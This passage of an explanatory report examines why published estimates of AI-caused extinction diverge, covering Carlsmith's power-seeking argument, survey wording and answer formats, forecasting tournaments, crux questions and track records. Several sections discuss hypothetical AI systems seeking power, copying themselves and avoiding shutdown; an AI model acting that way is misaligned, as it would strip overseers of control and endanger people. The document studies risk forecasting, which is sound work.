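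Hinton has said that his own estimate is above 50%, but that he usually quotes 10–20% to allow for colleagues who think the risk is lower. Because the lower figure already takes his colleagues' opinions into account, a panel that averaged it with their estimates would count those opinions twice.

Nanda's "at least 10%", like Hubinger's figure, is only a lower limit, so averaging it with other estimates requires guessing how far above 10% he meant. Researchers running a forecasting study would ask for one number, and might ask about the same event by 2030, 2050 and 2100 to check that the answers are consistent. One advantage of interviews over the 2022 tournament is that the interviewees have seen the AI models of 2026.

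### Reviews of the same argument

In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems pursuing power against their makers' wishes would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Reviewers of the report assessed the same event with the same deadline, and their estimates were still far apart, which suggests that vague wording does not cause most of the disagreement.

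He split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. People can afford to build AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation (65%).
2. Companies and governments have good reason to build and use them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to make than dangerous ones that still look attractive (40%).
4. Some of the dangerous ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
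5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers to review the report, and many gave their own overall probability for the same outcome. Eight of the published estimates are below.

| Reviewer | Probability by 2070 | Band |
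|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, AI safety researcher | Above 77% | 10–100% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 65% | 10–100% |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 9% | 1–10% |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 3.5% | 1–10% |
| David Wallace, philosopher of physics | 2% | 1–10% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, researcher | 0.5% | 0.1–1% |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 0.4% | 0.1–1% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% | Below all four bands |

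The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Without Thorstad's estimate, the ratio is still about 190. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so the table doesn't show how common each view is among experts. It does show that people can differ this much even when they use the same definition and deadline and have carefully read the same argument.

Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the six steps. A reviewer who gave each step two-thirds of Carlsmith's probability would get a total about eleven times lower than his, or roughly 0.45%, which is close to Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's figures. Small disagreements about each step can therefore produce a tenfold difference in the total. The extreme estimates require much larger disagreements. A reviewer who gave all six steps the same probability would need about 96% for each to reach Soares's total,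 61% to reach Carlsmith's and 8% to reach Thorstad's.

Soares objected to the method of splitting the argument into many steps. He argued that people are reluctant to put any single step close to 100%, so the total tends to be too low. He also thought that a catastrophe could happen without passing through every step on the list. Thorstad thought Carlsmith had given too little support for the claim that capable AI systems would tend to seek power.

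Some have since changed their estimates or given new ones. Nanda's 2026 estimate of "at least 10%" is close to his earlier 9%, but it refers to extinction and has no deadline, so comparing the two doesn't show whether he has become more worried. Carlsmith's revision is clearer because the event and the deadline stayed the same. In 2022 he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, which moved it from the 1–10% band to the top band.

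## How the question and the choice of panel change the answer

Unlike Carlsmith's two figures, most published estimates differ in the event or deadline they cover, and often in the answer format and how the organisers recruited people. Some of these choices only double a median estimate, but one change of answer format cut the median by a factor of 750,000.

### The event, the wording and the deadline

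In the 2022 tournament, the same people estimated the risk of both catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The median AI expert's estimate was four times higher for catastrophe than for extinction, and the median superforecaster's was between five and six times higher. Permanent disempowerment is harder to compare, because AI Impacts combined it with extinction in a single question.

AI Impacts used three versions of that question in its 2023 survey. One asked about future AI advances causing the outcome, another about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it, and the third about AI advances causing it within 100 years.

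| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, perhaps because naming a specific cause makes the danger easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either the researchers expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

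AI researchers also give inconsistent answers about dates. Some questions in the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked for the year by which an event would have, say, a 50% chance of having happened, while others asked for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. Consistent answers to the two forms would match, but for every prediction question the researchers' answers depended on the form. The organisers averaged the two forms, which gives a single figure but doesn't show which form is closer to what people believe.

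The deadline also affects how far apart two groups appear. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 1.1% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 0.03%, a ratio of 37. The ratio was 200 for 2030 and eight for 2100.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers showed people ten probabilities for comparison, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and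 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

With a population of 8 billion, the first survey's median for all causes corresponds to 400 million expected deaths, and the second's corresponds to about 530 deaths. People whose answers change this much probably have no settled estimate, so neither median is a good measure of what the public believes.

The organisers changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the drop. One reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested testing this by showing some people rare events as percentages and others common events in the "1 in X" form.

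Either form could have distorted the answers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), percentages are awkward for chances below 1% because they need decimals. In the "1 in X" form, some people compare the sizes of X and think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake in the follow-up might have written a very large X to express great fear.

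Only members of the public answered in both forms, so it is uncertain whether professionals would be as inconsistent. In the discussion below the announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their median for extinction by AI would fall from 0.38% to 0.00038%, which is below all four bands.

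Examples may also have influenced the tournament participants, raising some estimates and lowering others. Their briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The experts' median of 3% was close to that figure, but the superforecasters had the same list and ended up far below it. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above the briefing's highest figures, around 10%, because they saw those as the extreme view.

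### Answers in bins

Some surveys ask people to choose from a list of ranges, or bins. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a March 2026 survey by Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment and offered seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%".

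The lowest bin covers the bottom two of the four bands and the part of the third band up to 5%. The tournament's median estimates for extinction by AI, 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, would both go in this bin, which would hide the eightfold gap between them. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares gave each answer the value at the middle of its bin, so "Under 5%" counted as 2.5%, even for someone who believed the risk was 0.01%, a figure 250 times smaller.

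Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, which Kestin and Soares summarize as a rise from 50% to 70%. Those figures are the bins' midpoints, so the true median afterwards could have been anywhere from 60% to 80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same bin both times.

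The audience's starting median was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, when they could write any number. The bins may have contributed to the difference, but other things did too. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, an assumption that the AI Impacts question doesn't include. To measure the effect of the bins alone, an organiser would have to give half of one audience the bins and let the other half write any number.

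### Who joins and who stays

According to *Fight Club*, an article on the financial media site tastylive, the tournament's organisers recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells forecasts. They looked for experts through existential-risk organisations, university departments, research laboratories and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, so the recruitment may have raised the experts' median estimate.

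To see how much recruitment could have mattered, suppose, as an extreme case, that 12 of the 29 AI specialists (about 42%) had attended a meetup and that they gave the 12 highest estimates. Without them, the median would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 estimates. That would be about 0.6%, since nearly all the estimates were spread roughly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.1% and near certainty. This is less than twice the superforecasters' 0.38%, so in this case recruitment would explain most of the eightfold gap. The real effect was almost certainly smaller, because some meetup attendees probably gave low estimates.

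Attendance doesn't prove bias either. Someone who studies AI and concludes that it is dangerous may join the movement for that reason, so leaving attendees out would remove informed opinions along with preconceived ones.

The estimates for nuclear war also count against the idea that the movement's views determined the experts' numbers. The median expert put the chance of extinction by nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is influential among effective altruists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over roughly the same period at 0.1%. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so his figure for extinction alone could be no higher. If the experts had adopted the movement's figures, their estimate for nuclear war would have been several times lower. Experts may instead tend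 to give higher figures than superforecasters for extinction from any cause.

Of the 169 people who started, 111 finished, roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. Because 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, experts fell from 47% of the panel to about 35%. The median of the whole panel could therefore have moved towards the superforecasters' view even if nobody had changed their mind.

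One reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months on such a project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more inclined to accept arguments for extinction. This is a guess, since nobody tested the participants' personalities. Participants who joined the discussion gave more ordinary reasons for losing interest. One had spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for teammates' feedback.

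A median can also change when organisers ask a group much the same question again. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38% in the main tournament and 0.225% in a separate survey. Different people may have answered the second time, or some may have changed their minds.

### Familiarity with safety arguments

Experts in AI don't all know the arguments about its dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers, about 10% of those invited. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field didn't ask for probabilities, so the results can't be converted into probability bands.

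Respondents also rated how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had either never heard the term or knew it only by name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, which Field's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it.

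Those who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in agreement. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation is weak support for this, and causation may partly run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

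Field also tested whether reading changes minds by giving each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of how years of study might change someone's views.

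The Harvard event had a clearer effect on newcomers. Before the talk, familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to people's estimates. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about it chose a higher bin and none chose a lower one. Among ten self-described experts, two chose a lower bin and the rest did not change. The experts' result could be chance, given how few there were, but the newcomers' result suggests that a survey taken just after a persuasive talk would find more concern than one taken a day earlier.

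The mix of professions may matter more than what the respondents had read. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, the average rating was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly toward agreement. If Field had surveyed only safety researchers and academics, in equal numbers, the average would have been about 2.4, clearly toward disagreement. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded Field's survey.

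The result also depends on which statement a survey asks about. In the same sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. A newspaper could report either figure as what experts think, though at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### A narrower question

Experts and superforecasters can agree much more closely when the event is smaller, closer in time and more familiar. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028, and how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would affect that risk. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising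 to 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The organisers' summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute), describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no separate median, so we can't tell exactly how close the two groups were. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a smaller project, also found similar medians on a narrow epidemic question, but it had only six subject experts and five superforecasters.

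The experts' main figure may have gone out of date within months of the survey. The median respondent expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. By the experts' conditional answer, the risk was then closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%, which moves it up a band. In a scenario where AI could help half of all non-experts make a flu virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

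These are annual risks, so they aren't directly comparable with estimates of the risk by 2100. A 0.3% chance every year from 2026 to 2100 would mean about a 20% chance of at least one such epidemic. The same belief falls in the 0.1–1% band as an annual risk and in the top band as a risk for the rest of the century.

Similar medians can also hide large differences between individuals. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a nearly identical question, except that the event also included outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates covered a factor of 200.

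Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. By then they had seen one another's forecasts and the results of a trial in which AI had not helped novices with laboratory work. The median fell to 0.2% and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters saw the forecasts and the trial results at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the closer agreement.

The tournament (XPT) included questions about diseases of different origins and severity, and the gap between superforecasters and biosecurity experts depended heavily on which event they were forecasting. The figures below are medians for 2100. Those for pathogens that kill more than 1% of the population come from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and the others come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Each ratio is the higher median divided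 by the lower.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A natural pathogen kills more than 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.85% | 1.2 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The two groups roughly agree about natural pathogens, for which there are many historical cases, and disagree most about extinction, for which there are none. There were only 14 biosecurity experts, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap between the first row and the last is too large to be explained by who happened to answer. Wording can't explain it either, because both groups answered the same question in each row.

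### What remains when the wording is the same

For extinction by AI, too, all the tournament's participants had the same event, deadline and briefing, and answered in percentages. Even so, the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'.

Carelessness probably explains some of the remaining spread. One participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Very low estimates are also unreliable.

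Neither problem is likely to explain the disagreement among the AI experts, nearly all of whom gave estimates between 0.1% and near certainty. An expert who answers 1% and one who answers 50% are answering the same question with numbers familiar from everyday life. The same is true of most of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose estimates were also far apart.

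## Whether debate or track records can settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried two ways to find out whether the experts or the superforecasters are right about AI. It had the two sides argue to see whether one would persuade the other, and it checked whose earlier forecasts had come true. Neither method has shown which group to believe about extinction. If one had, a risk report could print that group's band and leave out the other.

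### Four months of paid argument

The 2022 tournament gave the two sides a good chance to convince each other. It offered bonuses for persuasive reasons, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. But superforecasters and experts first discussed the questions in separate groups, which may have hardened some opinions before the two sides met.

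In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say that the failure to converge would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian, meaning that they updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, a person's new odds on a claim are her old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A thoughtful opponent's opinion is evidence, so each side should have moved at least a little towards the other.

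They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This is weak evidence of bias, because people who sincerely expect the danger to come after 2030 would forecast the same way. But the strongest believers also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, which is harder to explain by sincere belief alone.

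In the 2023 debate between opposed camps, the sceptics' final median for existential catastrophe was 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832. The concerned camp's was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. To move from the first estimate to the second, even an unbiased sceptic would need evidence about 208 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, and few arguments about the future are that strong.

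After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the case for worrying. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 debate partly to test this, and at the end they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is difficult, and that the case for worrying about AI rests on theory without real examples. The concerned participants described the sceptics' position in nearly the same way. The sceptics could also explain why their opponents thought AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) was an unsolved problem that companies had commercial reasons to neglect.

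Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause of the disagreement. Some participants still complained that the other side had misread them, and a person can summarize an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. But the gap remained after the sceptics had done a median of 80 hours' work, so more reading is unlikely to close it.

### What a crux is worth

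A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The organisers of the 2023 debate turned the most promising ideas for cruxes into 33 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and the organisers asked them to spend about an hour on each of four more.

For each question, a participant estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The organisers used these answers and the participant's overall estimate to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. A question is valuable if its answer is uncertain and would greatly change the participant's estimate of the risk, so an alarming but very unlikely event makes a poor question.

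Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. They measure each change on a logarithmic scale, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For a move from an old probability *q* to a new one *p*, the following formula reproduces their result for Alice:

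D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's move to 28% scores 0.00797 and her move to 15.7% scores 0.00267. The question's value is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each move: 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045. The most valuable possible question would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which would be worth 0.217 to someone at 20%. Alice's question is therefore worth about 2% of the maximum.

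The real questions were of similar quality. Each participant's own best question scored a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned camp and 9.5% among the sceptics. Six questions were worth nothing to the median member of either camp, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

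Sceptics can't consistently expect to change their minds much. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of moving up to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. If she thought the evidence of the next few years would probably persuade her, she would have to raise her estimate now.

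### The best crux and the worst

The organisers also calculated whether each question would bring pairs of opponents closer together. Of the questions with an answer by 2030, the best for this was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of that year that the most advanced models could make plans for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael.

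| Estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought the finding was 15% likely, and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely. A compromise of 22% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

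Even that point depends on the compromise. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7, because Yael's expected future estimate must equal the present one and Blake's barely moves. The gap is expected to narrow only if we give some weight to Blake's view that the finding is unlikely. If the finding does occur, the two will be further apart in percentage points than they were in 2023.

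The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence would therefore come from the concerned camp, whose median would fall from 25% to about 23% if there were no such finding.

Other questions would push the camps further apart. The worst was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. For the concerned camp, this was the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said the news would not change their estimate. For the sceptics, the most valuable question was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates. Each camp would revise its views mainly if people like its own members did so. That may be reasonable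 if those people had learned something new, but it gives the other side no reason to change its estimate.

The camps did not even agree on which events would be bad news. The organisers asked participants how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

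The year 2030 may also be too early to separate the camps. Both expected AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work to arrive by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned camp. They disagreed about what would follow. For AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, the concerned median was 12% and the sceptical median 0.02%. For severe harm from AI over a thousand years, which the camps put at 40% and 30%, they differed mainly on timing:

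| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The sceptics more or less expect a quiet decade, but a quiet decade would also fit the concerned camp's view if the danger came in the 2040s. The sceptics' forecast for the years after 2200 can't be tested in time to help a government now.

### Better questions from interviews

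The 2023 participants may have failed to find the right cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would shift that probability considerably. The interviewers could then ask what else would matter if that event happened, so the answers formed a branching tree.

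The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them superforecasters and one with a comparable record, estimated how much each answer would change their view of the risk. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. If the two sets were equally informative, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40.

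The best popular question was worth 0.28% of the maximum, so an average nine times that of the popular questions is still small, at no more than about 2.5%. The top question from the interviews, at 6.3%, concerned large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response to them, and it would be better to have evidence before such deaths occur.

All eight forecasters were relatively sceptical, and eight people's judgments of how they would react to unlikely events are a weak basis for ranking questions. The forecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, whereas the experts also valued questions about whether researchers had aligned advanced AI. McCaslin and colleagues treat this difference as weak evidence, but it matches the split between the two camps in 2023. The trees help people choose what to watch, but they don't lead the two groups to watch the same things.

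### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions had early deadlines, so the Forecasting Research Institute could score them in 2025. By then it knew the outcomes of 38 of 172 questions, presumably with each deadline counted separately. The questions about AI included four on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of those four.

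| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
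| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected the Olympiad gold medal too late, the superforecasters in 2035 and the experts in 2030, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

The four results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on whether they are separate pieces of evidence. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who foresaw one would probably have foreseen the others. If they count as a single observation of average strength, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

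The experts' advantage did not carry over to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists may expect quick progress in their own field, which would have helped their forecasts on AI because AI did progress quickly.

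Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The Institute also sorted participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-range forecasts and compared the groups' estimates of risk for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. A reader who trusted only the best short-range forecasters would still find both high and low estimates of extinction.

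Other contests sometimes show similar errors about AI. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) recounts that, in an earlier round of forecasts on MATH and MMLU, the true scores were far into the upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible, and that its author had also underestimated progress. For 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Forecasters may be learning to expect rapid progress, which would make mistakes from 2022 a poor guide to who is more accurate today.

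### Why accuracy up to 2025 says little about 2100

In 2022, before the tournament began, Karger and colleagues wrote that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk. This is because the absence of a rare event is only weak evidence for one low forecast over another. Suppose an observer thinks the tournament's superforecasters and experts are equally likely to be right. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the median expert gave 0.35%. If 2030 passes without one, the median superforecaster will have given that outcome a 99.99% chance and the median expert 99.65%. The observer's confidence in the superforecasters should then rise from 50% to 50.09%.

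Waiting longer helps little. In 2023, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned camp's was 20%. If the century ends safely, an observer who initially gave the two camps equal odds of being right should be only about 55.5% confident in the sceptics, since the concerned camp also thought a safe century was more likely than not. A catastrophe would settle the argument almost completely in favour of the concerned camp, but few or no people would be left to use the answer.

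The questions with early answers test a different skill from estimating the risk of extinction by AI. Many in the tournament covered unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why the simple rules did so well. Someone who always expects tomorrow to resemble today will have an excellent record until something new happens, such as extinction by AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. They also cite research in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years. The forecasts for 2100 extend three times as far as those 25-year questions.

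Finally, correct predictions about AI's abilities bear on only part of the argument. The camps of 2023 agreed that powerful AI would probably come this century, so a forecaster could predict every AI test score correctly and still be wrong about whether such systems would kill people. Faster progress gives superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates of the risk. In the tournament, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction when they assumed human-level AI by 2070. If the experts' figure stayed the same, that increase would shrink the eightfold gap between the two groups to less than twofold.

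The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but the result will again be evidence about what AI can do.

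### The case for each group

People who favour the experts can point to the four benchmark results. The superforecasters gave low estimates for extinction partly because they believed human-level AI was far away, and events since 2022 have counted against that belief. The experts' technical knowledge also matters more when there are no past catastrophes to count.

The reply is that the experts were also wrong about AI, though less so than the superforecasters, and were further off about climate technology. Their high estimates may also partly reflect how the organisers recruited them, or a general tendency to give high figures, since their estimates for nuclear war were high too.

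The case for trusting the superforecasters rests on their forecasting record. They also have less professional stake in whether AI is dangerous. They usually start from how often similar events have happened, which makes them less likely to be swayed by vivid stories with many uncertain steps.

In one large Good Judgment Inc. project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for only 214 days. Past frequencies are a less useful starting point when people disagree about which past cases resemble AI. Nobody has shown that superforecasters can tell a 0.4% risk from a 4% risk over 80 years, and they did worse on the four AI benchmarks than the people they disagree with.

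The scores give a stronger reason to keep both groups' forecasts than to choose between them. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. That gain comes from ordinary short-range questions, on which individual errors tend to cancel out. For extinction, where the estimates span many orders of magnitude, nobody has been able to check whether the median is more accurate than a typical individual estimate.

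## Each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts

Neither debate nor track records have shown whose estimate of extinction risk is right, so a careful report will often give a range. A range such as 0.1–10% can mean that each expert is unsure, or that the experts are confident in different estimates. Forecasters can measure how much of the range comes from uncertainty and how much from disagreement if they ask every expert for a range as well as a central estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for questions about AI's abilities and use, but it doesn't appear to have collected such ranges for the probability of catastrophe.

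### The law of total variance

The variance of a set of values is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose each expert on a panel gives a whole distribution of possible values. Imagine picking an expert at random, drawing one value from that expert's distribution, and repeating this many times. The law of total variance gives the variance of all the values drawn:

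total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For *n* experts with equal weight, let μᵢ be expert *i*'s mean, σᵢ² that expert's own variance, and *m* the average of all the means. Then

V = (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ² + (1/*n*) Σ (μᵢ − *m*)²

The σᵢ² part measures each expert's own uncertainty, and the (μᵢ − *m*)² part measures disagreement between experts. The total is just the sum of these two parts because any value *x* drawn from expert *i*'s distribution differs from *m* by (*x* − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − *m*). Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(*x* − μᵢ)(μᵢ − *m*). For each expert, *x* − μᵢ averages to zero, so the cross term does too.

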